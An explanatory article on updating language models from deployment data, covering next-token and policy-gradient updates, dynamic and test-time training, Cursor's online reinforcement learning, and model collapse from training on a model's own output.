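# Self-supervised and conversation-based learning signals for updating a language model during use, and how they fail

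## What it means to update a model during use

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for everything that could come next. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models, as do the autocomplete tools in code editors. Developers normally train a model before releasing it, and the numbers inside it then stay fixed until the next version. Updating a model during use means that the developer keeps changing those numbers after release, with data that arises while people are using the model.

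Hardly anyone labels the data from a model's use as good or bad, so the training signal has to come from the text the model reads, its own output, or the way users respond. All of these signals can improve a model, but they can also go wrong, sometimes in ways that only show up after many updates.

### Weights, tokens and the gradient step

These numbers are the model's weights. A neural network consists of many simple units, and each connection between two units has a weight that sets how strongly one affects the other. A single weight means very little on its own. *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, a November 2026 article in the Hindustan Times, gives values such as -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 and says that even a specialist would struggle to work out from them what a model does.

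Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, chunks about the length of a short word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The next-token loss is

loss = −log p(actual next token | text so far)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 4.6. To reduce the loss, the training software works out for every weight whether a small increase would push the loss up or down, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. A gradient step then moves all the weights slightly downhill:

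new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A model uses the same weights to predict all text, so an update on one sentence also shifts its predictions for unrelated text. Enough updates on new material can erase old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*, modern large models are no less prone to it.

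There are easier ways to change what a model does than updating its weights. The context window is the text the model works from while it computes a reply, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. A correction placed there affects the next reply and disappears when the conversation ends. A memory file lasts longer because it is stored text that ordinary software copies back into the context window when it seems relevant. In Snowflake's *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a demonstration from October 2026, a user asked a sales assistant for the year's order count, and it answered 11,450 instead of 10,891 because it had counted test orders. The user complained, and a reviewer approved a one-line rule about excluding test orders. When a different user later asked about another period, the assistant retrieved the rule and got the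 count right without any change to its weights.

That rule is a sentence that anyone can read, correct or delete. A lesson in the weights isn't stored in one place where someone could do the same. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the operator can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. There are hints that this may become easier. The Hindustan Times article reports a claim by Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a known fault in a small language model by editing its weights, though the models it worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

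### Once round the cycle

The simplest version of the cycle runs in a code editor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to a reinforcement-learning framework, describes a model that suggests code completions. The editor reports a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the user types something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab. The training software turns that report into a reward, updates the model with a gradient step and sends it back to the editor for the next suggestion.

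Updating a model at commercial scale follows the same steps, with more processing and testing between them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, distils them into rewards, computes an adjustment to all the weights, and tests the result for regressions. If the test results look good, Cursor releases the new version. The whole round takes about five hours.

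How much data goes into each update matters a good deal. At one extreme, weights change while the model is still reading: Transformer describes Google's Titans design, in which a small memory module updates its own weights whenever the incoming text is surprising, while the large core model stays frozen. An update can also wait until a conversation ends, or pool many users' conversations, as Composer's does. A single conversation provides a lot of information about one person but weak evidence for changing a model that everybody shares. Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues found the training objective noisy enough to require large batches. Pooling also limits the influence of malicious users. Transformer points out that if every piece of user feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily make a model racist.

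Updates also differ in how long they last. Some, as is usual in test-time training, apply only to the current input and are then discarded, so a bad update affects only one answer. A persistent update affects later ones, because the next update starts from the changed model and takes its signal from replies that model produced. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option that trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of a frozen base model. A developer can keep an adapter for months and still remove it, which is much harder when the changes were made to the base model itself.

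### Where the signal gets its information

A system can take the same gradient step on very different evidence. What the update can teach depends on where that evidence came from.

| Source of the signal | What the training software computes | Information the model lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Next-token loss on documents, code or users' messages | Yes: whatever the text holds, true or false |
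| Text the model writes | Next-token loss on its own output, treated as the correct answer (a pseudo-label) | None, unless something outside the model picks which outputs to keep |
| Confidence or self-agreement | A reward from its own probabilities, or from how often its repeated answers match (an intrinsic reward) | None |
| Coherence | A reward for replies that fit the conversation, or answers that fit one another | Only what the user's turns, or a separate judging model, contribute |
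| The user's reaction | A score from an accepted edit, a complaint or the next message | Yes: evidence about this reply and this user |

The two entries are "none" because a confidence score depends only on the weights, the prompt and some random sampling, so it cannot contain a fact about the world that was missing from all of them. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" four times out of five when someone asks for the capital of Australia. A reward for agreement will push it towards answering "Sydney" every time, although the same reward would have made it more accurate if its usual answer had been "Canberra". Such signals can bring out knowledge a model partly has, but they cannot show when it is wrong.

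Coherence is harder to classify as an internal or external signal. The user's messages are new to the model, but if the model itself judges whether its reply fits them, the signal is only as reliable as that judgment. User reactions come from outside the model, but they are evidence of whether someone accepted a reply, not of whether it was correct.

### From a reward to a changed model

A next-token loss comes with a target: the token that actually followed. A reward is only a number attached to a whole reply, and turning it into a weight update takes another piece of mathematics, the policy gradient. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over replies, π(reply | context). The method samples a reply, observes its reward, and moves the weights in the direction that would make that reply more likely, in proportion to the reward:

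gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log π(reply | context) ]

Since log π of a reply is minus its summed next-token loss, this amounts to training the model on its own reply, with a larger update for a larger reward and a reversed update for a negative one. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes an example from Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p exceeds 0.25. Nobody has to build a separate predictor of acceptance. However, the update formula holds only for replies sampled from the policy that is being changed. Each step makes the old replies out of date, which is why Cursor puts so much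 effort into getting new versions to users quickly.

Left to itself, this procedure chases the reward wherever it leads, including into its mistakes. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model. In the arrangement described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

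average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over replies drawn from π, of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, and β sets the price. The best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(reply) = π_ref(reply) × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof solves that equation for the reward and substitutes the result into the objective, which leaves β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π*.

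If the reference model gives one reply a probability of 90% and another 10%, and only the second has a reward of 1 while the first has 0, the optimum raises the second reply's probability to 23% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.25. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, so the procedure reweights replies the model could already produce.

When a model is updated repeatedly, the choice of reference model matters as much as β. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the exponentials multiply, and after n rounds the optimum is the original distribution times exp(n × reward / β). Four rounds at β = 1 therefore reach the same 86% as one round at β = 0.25. Penalizing distance from the previous round's model limits how much the model changes per round, but not how far it can eventually move from the original.

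### Deployed systems in late 2026

Cursor is the clearest public case of a product that updates weights from use. In September 2025, its suggestion model, Tab, was handling over 400 million requests a day, and each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor later began updating its agent model, Composer, in the same way, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison between versions, the agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. All these figures are Cursor's own. The Composer account dates from March 2026, and the schedule may have changed since.

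The large general assistants very probably still run on frozen weights between releases. Transformer stated this outright in January 2026, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote the same month that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models. More recent first-hand evidence comes from Anthropic's help pages. *Is my data used for model training?* lists the conditions under which the company uses consumers' chats and coding sessions, mainly that the user allows it. *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting* says that withdrawing permission keeps a user's data out of future training runs but does not remove it from models already trained or runs already under way. This describes separate training runs, each of which starts with collected conversations and ends with a new model.

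The releases of November 2026 fit the same pattern. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each with its own name and most with a fixed identifier for developers. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff in June. A name and a cutoff date do not prove that a model stays the same after release, and the Oxford paper criticizes how little outsiders can see of how often companies update their models. But a lab that had switched to continuously updating its main assistant would also have had to change how it tests and documents the model, since test results describe the version tested.

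### Whether weight updates are needed

An Oxford paper illustrates the everyday case for updating a model during use with a hypothetical coding assistant that was trained in January, knows nothing of a software library released in March, and repeats a mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. Cursor's engineers give a narrower reason. Training in simulated environments works well for code because a computer is easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is harder to simulate, and live use involves real people.

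The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the broadest argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He says current training depends on tasks that a lab can run thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point, which is impossible with a court case or an election. The information a model would need for such work appears only in deployment, he argues. He estimates that labs use 30–50% of their computing power to serve users, yet they discard this information. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating.

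The opposing view is that the context window can do this job. New employees often take six months to become useful, and Patel himself asks why those six months could not go into a long enough context. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* that models learn and adapt very well within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the cost of running them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that absorbs researchers while plain scaling achieves the same result.

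Patel answers that a store of context that grows with every user and every month cannot scale, and that compressing experience into weights is part of what makes it general. He also cites a remark by Amodei that performance may degrade when a model serves longer contexts than it trained on. This is weak evidence, and Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

The Snowflake demonstration weakens the case for weight updates, because one user's correction reached another user through a sentence in a database, without any gradient step. This works well for facts and rules. Tab learned when to make a suggestion and when not to, across every programming language and every user's habits, from millions of accepted and rejected suggestions. That skill would be hard to write down in a memory file. Cursor's figures compare one set of weights with another, so they can't show how well putting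 the same feedback in a long context would have worked, but the case that weight updates are necessary is strongest for skills like this.

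## Learning from the text the model reads

A model can train on any text it reads, because each token can be compared with the model's prediction of it. Developers train models this way before release, on text they have collected and filtered. Training during use applies the same method to whatever text the model receives, such as an uploaded contract, a news feed or a chat.

### The update, one token at a time

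Each time a token arrives, the software computes the next-token loss for it, ℓ_t, and takes a gradient step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η × ∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Here W_(t−1) is the set of weights that made the prediction, ∇ℓ_t is the gradient, and η is the step size, or learning rate. The model predicts the next token with the new weights, W_t, and the cycle repeats. The software records each loss before it trains on that token, so the average loss over a document is a fair test of how well the model predicts.

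Suppose a model has only two tokens in its vocabulary, "six" and "eight", and has to finish the sentence "The library closes at". The library really closes at six. The model gives "six" a probability of 0.80 and "eight" 0.20. Models compute such probabilities from raw scores called logits, and with two tokens only the difference between the logits matters. Call that difference z. The probability of "eight" is then

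p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the slope of the loss when "eight" arrives is p − 1. With a learning rate of 1 on the logit, each appearance of "eight" therefore adds 1 − p to z.

At the start, z is −1.39. When a user writes that the library closes at eight, the update adds 0.80 to z, and p rises to about 0.36. The user repeats the sentence twice, and p rises to 0.51 and then 0.63. The model now favours the wrong closing time, although the user only repeated the claim and gave no evidence for it.

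Under this formula, an unfamiliar falsehood can change the model more than a familiar truth. If the first message had correctly said "six", the probability of "six" would have risen only from 0.80 to 0.83, because it was already high. Over many messages, the model learns how often people make each claim. If 70% of messages say "eight", the average loss is lowest when the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.7.

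### Dynamic evaluation

Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues proposed this method for neural language models in 2010. Their model updated its weights at every step through the text. The method became known as dynamic evaluation, in contrast to static evaluation, which keeps the weights fixed during the test.

Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, worked out a more careful version. They waited for five words before each update, which made the gradient less erratic, and added a pull back towards the weights the model had at the end of training:

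new weights = old weights − η × gradient + λ × (trained weights − old weights)

The last term makes the influence of earlier text fade exponentially, which helps when a document changes topic. The results are reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely words. With a further refinement that scaled each weight's step, perplexity fell from 57.7 to 51.1 on Wall Street Journal articles and from 66.1 to 44.3 on Wikipedia articles.

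One of their demonstrations illustrates what such updates teach. They took a model that had seen very little Spanish, had it read 10,000 characters of Spanish parliamentary debate, and asked it to continue. The model soon slipped back into English when its weights were fixed, but with updates running it kept producing Spanish-looking text to the end of the sample, including some words it had made up.

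The same team applied the method to transformers, the design behind current language models, in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues treated the weights as a second memory alongside the context window in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (2024). They found that updating the weights helped most when the text was unlike the training data. After they fine-tuned their models on similar books, a longer context window was a better use of the same computing power.

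*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested the method on recent open models. The experiment updated a small part of the network after every 128 tokens, let the model see only about the last 2,000 tokens, and reset the weights for each document. The updates reduced the loss over a book by 5–8% on three models with ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a model look up earlier tokens directly. For the smallest model, widening the window to 32,000 tokens barely changed the loss (3.093 to 3.091), while the updates lowered it to 2.922.

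Two other models gained less than 1%. Most of their attention layers keep a compressed running summary that changes with every token, and Saka argues that this summary already has the effect that the gradient step would have. The argument has some theoretical support, but the comparison is between separately trained models, so other differences may contribute.

A lower loss did not mean that the model remembered what it had read. Saka also used RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and use details in long texts. Qwen3-4B, one of the models whose loss had fallen, got 84% right with the whole text in view and 32% with only the end of it. When it first updated its weights on the whole text and then saw only the end, it got 31%. The updates had shifted its predictions towards the document's vocabulary and style without retaining the details.

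### Training a model to be updated

Dynamic evaluation updates weights that were trained to work well without further updates. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) introduce TTT-E2E, a method that instead trains the starting weights to work well after they are updated.

Ordinary training chooses starting weights W_0 to minimise the average of ℓ_t(W_0). TTT-E2E chooses W_0 to minimise the average of ℓ_t(W_(t−1)), the loss after the model has learned from everything earlier in the document. For each training document, an inner loop updates the weights on the text as it would in use, and an outer loop adjusts W_0 so that those updates lead to better predictions. The outer loop requires gradients of gradients because it has to account for how a change in W_0 would alter every later update.

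A toy transformer without attention could carry information forward from earlier tokens only through weight updates. These updates helped only slightly when the starting weights were trained conventionally, but when the starting weights were trained for updating, the model performed almost as well as one with full attention.

The full-size version uses sliding-window attention over 8,000 tokens and updates its weights after every 1,000 tokens. Only the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the last quarter of the network's blocks change. MLPs are the layers that process each position separately, between the attention layers. Tandon and colleagues froze the rest because updating attention in the inner loop made the outer loop unstable. They also gave each updated block a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

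Tandon and colleagues tested models with 3 billion parameters on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E kept a slightly lower loss than full attention at every length, while the other designs that use a fixed amount of compute per token fell behind as the context grew. It also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention. However, its lead in loss comes mostly from the early tokens and is already present in the first 1,000, before any update has happened. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in early tokens because later updates will handle the rest. If so, the updates let the model keep up with full attention over a long text, but they don't explain the whole lead.

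The main drawback of TTT-E2E is slow training. At a context of 8,000 tokens, close to the length used for most pretraining, it trained 3.4 times slower than full attention. The compression also loses details, as in Saka's tests. When the researchers hid a pass-key in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time, TTT-E2E 6%, and a sliding-window model with no updates 7%.

### Storing the next state

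*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a way to add updates to existing models without redesigning them, by changing a matrix that each MLP already has, the down-projection. TTT-NTP, the method Ouyang, Cai and Hu present in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), updates the same matrix but changes what goes into it.

At position t, an MLP turns its input into a list of numbers, z_t, and the down-projection W multiplies z_t to produce the layer's output. A single write adds

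ΔW = (P × h_(t+1)) × z_tᵀ

to that matrix. Here h_(t+1) is the model's internal state at the same layer once it has read the next token, and P is a matrix that the model learned beforehand to translate this state into a suitable form. If something resembling z_t turns up again, the new term pushes the output towards the state that came next the first time. Each write therefore stores a link between one internal state and the next, with no fact or sentence as such.

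The model first needs extra pretraining (0.4 billion tokens for Llama-3.1-8B) so that it can use these writes. When a prompt arrives, TTT-NTP finds a single change to W that fits all the links in the prompt, or in its last 8,192 tokens if it is longer, with a penalty on large changes. After the model answers, the software restores the original weights. Fitting the links jointly was essential. When Ouyang and colleagues used a simpler write that did not account for how often a pattern occurred, frequent patterns dominated the rest, and Llama's average score on RULER fell from 55.8 to 12.6.

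On 215 questions from LongBench-v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama-3.1-8B from 25.6% to 31.2%, a gain of 5.6 points, and Mistral-7B from 26.5% to 30.2%, a gain of 3.7. These gains are less solid than they look because the same amount of extra pretraining without any updates gave 3.7 and 0.9 points. That leaves 1.9 and 2.8 points for the updates, or about four and six questions. Both models also started close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

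The RULER results are stronger. The extra pretraining alone lowered the average score by 5.9 points for Llama and 7.7 for Mistral, while TTT-NTP raised it by 3.9 and 3.0. These gains need not contradict the retrieval failures above, because the models in this test had full attention and could still look up the text in the prompt. The writes seem to help a model use text it can still access, but these results give no evidence that they can replace text that is no longer available. *Select-TTT* (2026) continues this work by making the writes selective, depending on the question.

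### When the text is a conversation

A book is one stream of text, and the model can try to predict all of it. A chat has two writers, and one of them is the model itself. The developer therefore has to decide which tokens count, and does so with a mask:

loss = − Σ m_t × log p(token t | everything before it) / Σ m_t

The mask m_t is 1 for tokens included in the loss and 0 for the rest. A token with m_t = 0 still appears in the context, so the model reads it but isn't trained to produce it.

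Training a model to predict the user's turns teaches it to write what users write, including their questions, spelling mistakes and complaints. Suppose the assistant says the library closes at eight and the user replies, "No, it closes at six." Training on that reply makes the model better at predicting that a user will object at this point, but it doesn't directly train the model to answer "six" the next time someone asks.

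The correction might still carry over, because the same weights produce both sides of the conversation, but one of Saka's results gives reason for doubt. After training on 100 facts in a plain question-and-answer layout, a model with 27 billion parameters correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions in that layout. It answered 30% correctly in the chat format, which has markers for user and assistant. With the fact placed in the prompt, it answered 80% correctly. The markers also offer some protection, since a model can learn to write like a user after the user's marker and like an assistant after its own, though nothing in the loss enforces that separation.

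Training on the assistant's turns teaches the model to repeat itself. In the library example, "eight" becomes more likely because the model just said it, even though the user immediately objected. Krause and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that updating a model while it generates text makes patterns in its output more likely to recur. TTT-E2E updates on its own output once it has written enough to fill a batch. Tandon and colleagues tested this by having it continue books for 8,000 tokens. Measured by a different language model, these continuations were more predictable than a full-attention model's, and the researchers judged about 20 samples reasonable. These results are reassuring about a single long answer, but the experiment did not test many rounds of training on a model's own samples.

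When developers fine-tune a model on conversations before release, they usually mask the user's turns so that the model trains only on the assistant's. This makes sense if people wrote or checked the assistant's replies. In live use the model writes the replies itself, so the same mask trains it on its own output and excludes the user's turns, which contain the only new information.

| Tokens that count | What the model learns to produce | When to choose this mask |
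|---|---|---|
| Uploaded documents and tool output | Text in the style and vocabulary of that material | The natural default for adapting to a long file or a codebase |
| User turns | Messages like the user's | Brief adaptation to someone's terminology, or building a simulated user |
| Assistant turns | Its own replies again | Only if something outside the model has selected or corrected them |
| Everything | Both sides of the conversation | Plain text without speakers; risky for chats |

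Even the default is hard to apply, because people paste documents into their messages and the software has to tell the pasted text from the rest. The documents can also be wrong or malicious. The case for each mask rests on what the loss computes, since the experiments by Saka, Tandon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used books, court opinions and benchmark texts, and did not compare masks on live chats.

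### What the loss leaves out

Next-token loss measures how predictable a text is. Minimising it gives the model information from outside itself, unlike entropy minimisation, a form of test-time training that rewards a model for being confident. But the loss does not measure whether that information is true.

Saka tested this with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. After a single pass over a sentence, the model completed it as taught only 3% of the time. After 20 passes, it did so every time in the original wording and half the time when the question was rephrased. A real model at these settings thus needs more training than the two-token example, but it can still learn false statements.

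The loss doesn't measure how important text is. Saka tried scaling each update by how surprising the text was, but this did no better than a smaller constant learning rate. In court opinions, the most surprising tokens were docket numbers. Conversely, "Please don't delete the backups" may be the most important sentence in a conversation, but it produces a small loss and a small update because its wording is ordinary.

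A model can also learn to predict a sentence without learning to use it. In another of Saka's experiments, a model trained on the statement of a rule could recite it perfectly but sorted new examples at chance level, scoring 0.50 out of 1. Saka then trained the model to reproduce the judgments it made when the rule was in its prompt. That gave a score of 0.86, close to the 0.88 it reached with the rule in the prompt. Both methods changed the same set of weights, so the difference came from the training target.

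### Updates that researchers kept

The main results for TTT-E2E and TTT-NTP come from updates that last for only one text, so they provide little evidence about a model that keeps what it learns. A few experiments left the updates in place.

Rannen-Triki and colleagues ran a model through 100 books in a row. With fixed weights, the average loss was 2.26 per token. Updating the weights as the model read reduced the loss to 2.23 when the updates carried over between books, and to 2.20 when the weights were reset at the start of each book. The model that carried its updates over had specialised in the previous book, and it often did worse than the fixed model for a while after a new book began.

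In the experiment closest to a persistent deployment, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021, *Mind the Gap*) took a model trained on news up to September 2017 and kept updating it as it read the news of 2018 and 2019 in order of publication. On words that had newly come into use, such as "Novichok", perplexity fell from 109.73 to 66.26. Over all words it fell only from 22.45 to 22.17, and the model still went out of date, though more slowly. Updating worked better on scientific abstracts, where perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, lower than the 21.38 of a comparison model whose original training data included the test period. Updating also caused some forgetting of older text. On news, changing only 198,000 of the model's 287 million parameters worked as well as changing all of them.

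Saka made more drastic updates and kept them, writing 30 CounterFact statements into a 4-billion-parameter model one after another, with 20 passes each and no reset. Afterwards, the model answered 23% of the rephrased questions as taught. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, largely because it often left out the marker the scoring program uses to find the answer. Under more lenient scoring, it still fell from 86% to 72%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

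This result comes from one small model in a single-author preprint, with 200 questions per test. But a learning rate five times lower harmed the maths score almost as much, so the result doesn't depend on one extreme setting. The contrast with the news experiment probably has to do with the text. A news feed brings varied new sentences every day, while Saka repeatedly trained the model on a few short ones, which is closer to what a model would get from a user who keeps insisting on the same claim.

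## Training a model on text it wrote itself

A chat assistant writes far more text than anyone could check, and a developer could train the model on all of it with the ordinary next-token loss. If nobody selects or corrects the text first, the model learns nothing from it on average. But the training still changes the weights, and over many rounds it can make the model's writing less varied.

### Why the average update is zero

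Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to a reply y in some context. The gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y) / π(y). To average it over the model's own samples, we weight each reply by π(y), which cancels the denominator:

average of ∇ log π(y) = Σ π(y) × ∇π(y) / π(y) = Σ ∇π(y)

Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities add up to one whatever the weights are, so their sum has no slope.

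The two-token library model gives "six" a probability of 0.80 and "eight" 0.20. Training it on its own output adds 0.80 to the logit difference z when it writes "eight" and subtracts 0.20 when it writes "six", so the average change is 0.2 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0. This calculation doesn't depend on the library's real closing time, so the training cannot teach the model when the library closes.

Training a model on its own unfiltered output amounts to a policy gradient update in which every reply gets the same reward. Because the model can only learn from differences in reward, this training gives it no learning signal.

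However, a single update is not zero. If the model writes "eight", the update makes that answer more likely, and the next sample comes from the changed model, with nothing to move the probability back towards 0.20.

The proof also assumes that every sample comes from the current weights, in the same context, and that none are discarded. Making several passes over one batch breaks this assumption, because after the first step the batch is no longer a sample from the current model. Further passes push the model towards whatever happened to be in the batch.

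### How sampling noise removes variety

Suppose that in each round a developer draws n samples from the model at one position in a text, then refits the model so that its probabilities match the frequencies in the sample. A token with probability p gets a new probability p′, which has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how much variety is left, because two independent samples disagree about whether to use this token with probability 2p(1 − p). Its average after one round is

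average of p′(1 − p′) = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

The token's expected probability never changes, but the expected variety shrinks every round. With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the expected variety falls from 0.09 to 0.09 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.033, in 100 rounds. Eventually the token's probability reaches either 1 or 0. If it reaches 0, the token can't return, because the model never samples it again. Since the expected probability is still 0.1, the token ends at 1 with probability 0.1 and at 0 with probability 0.9.

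Rare tokens disappear first. A token with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100 samples, while a token with probability 0.1 has about a 1 in 38,000 chance.

Population geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright-Fisher model, to describe how gene variants disappear from a population by chance. *Population genetics* (2024) gives a formula by which half the variety is lost after about n × log 2 rounds, where n is the number of samples in each round. With 100 samples this takes about 69 rounds, and with 2,100 it takes about 1,460. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies the Wright-Fisher model to image generators trained on their own pictures.

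Language models usually change less per round than this, because a gradient step moves them only part of the way towards the sample. If each round moves the model a tenth of the way, the variance is a hundred times smaller and variety is lost a hundred times more slowly. But the calculation treats one position in isolation, while a network uses the same weights everywhere, so a chance change in one context can affect others.

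### Sampling at a lower temperature

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours likely tokens when it writes. The software divides the logits by the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. At temperature 1, it samples from the model's actual distribution. At 0.5, it doubles every logit, which doubles the log-odds between two options and so squares the odds.

If a model gives one wording a probability of 0.60, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.5 they become 2.25 to 1, so that wording appears in 69% of the samples. A model refitted to those samples gives it a probability of 0.69. Sampling from the new model at the same temperature squares the odds again:

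0.60 → 0.69 → 0.84 → 0.96

One more round brings it to 0.998. The average update is no longer zero, because the training text comes from a narrower distribution than the one being trained. More samples would not help, because this shift is systematic rather than random. Researchers call it sharpening, the concentration of probability on outputs the model already preferred, whether or not they are right.

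A common setting called top-p has a similar effect. It drops the least likely tokens before sampling, so rare wordings can disappear from the training text in a single round.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the long-run damage its usual name, model collapse. The model first loses the rare parts of the original distribution (early collapse). Later, its output barely resembles that distribution and often has much less variety (late collapse). They trace the damage to sampling error, limits on what a network can represent, and imperfections in the training procedure.

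In the language experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue every block. They trained the next model on these continuations and had it continue the same blocks.

When none of the real articles were kept in the training data, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points over the generations of models. Keeping a random 10% of the articles in each round left only minor damage. In one example, the fifth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a long list of languages, and the ninth answered with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

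Sharpening probably explains part of this, because Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability. But they also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated, so errors were building up as well. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help and doubled the perplexity.

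### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that most earlier studies discarded too much by replacing the old data with the newest model's output, whereas text on the internet accumulates. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories and had each model write a new dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the original stories plus all those generated so far. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories for a model with 9 million parameters.

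| Training data for each new model | 1st model | 4th model | 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest stories only, written at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Newest stories only, but as many as in the accumulated set | 1.82 | 2.18 | not run |
| Original stories plus all later ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not run |

At temperature 0.3, the tenth model's loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000, which is consistent with the calculated effect of sharpening. Training on more synthetic stories slowed the damage but did not stop it, so size alone does not explain why the accumulated set worked. The small improvement in the last row is probably due to the extra training steps that came with more text.

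Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression. With replacement, each round adds a fresh dose of noise, and the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. With accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

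After 100 rounds, replacing the data each round multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by less than 1.64. If each round uses only synthetic data, but as much of it as accumulation would use, the multiplier is about 5.2 and keeps rising slowly.

Accumulation helped less with image generators. When the researchers trained them on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated pictures.

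### The dispute in 2026

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping 10% of the real data prevented most of the harm, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* confirms that replacing all the real data leads to collapse. Recent surveys mostly repeat this distinction. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when a model trains only on synthetic data, and *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites a proof that keeping any fixed share of real data limits how far a model can move from the true distribution.

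The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a model to have avoided it if the error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stricter result, strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from getting better at generalising. Both can be true, because a developer could keep a model's error bounded and still find that more data had stopped improving it.

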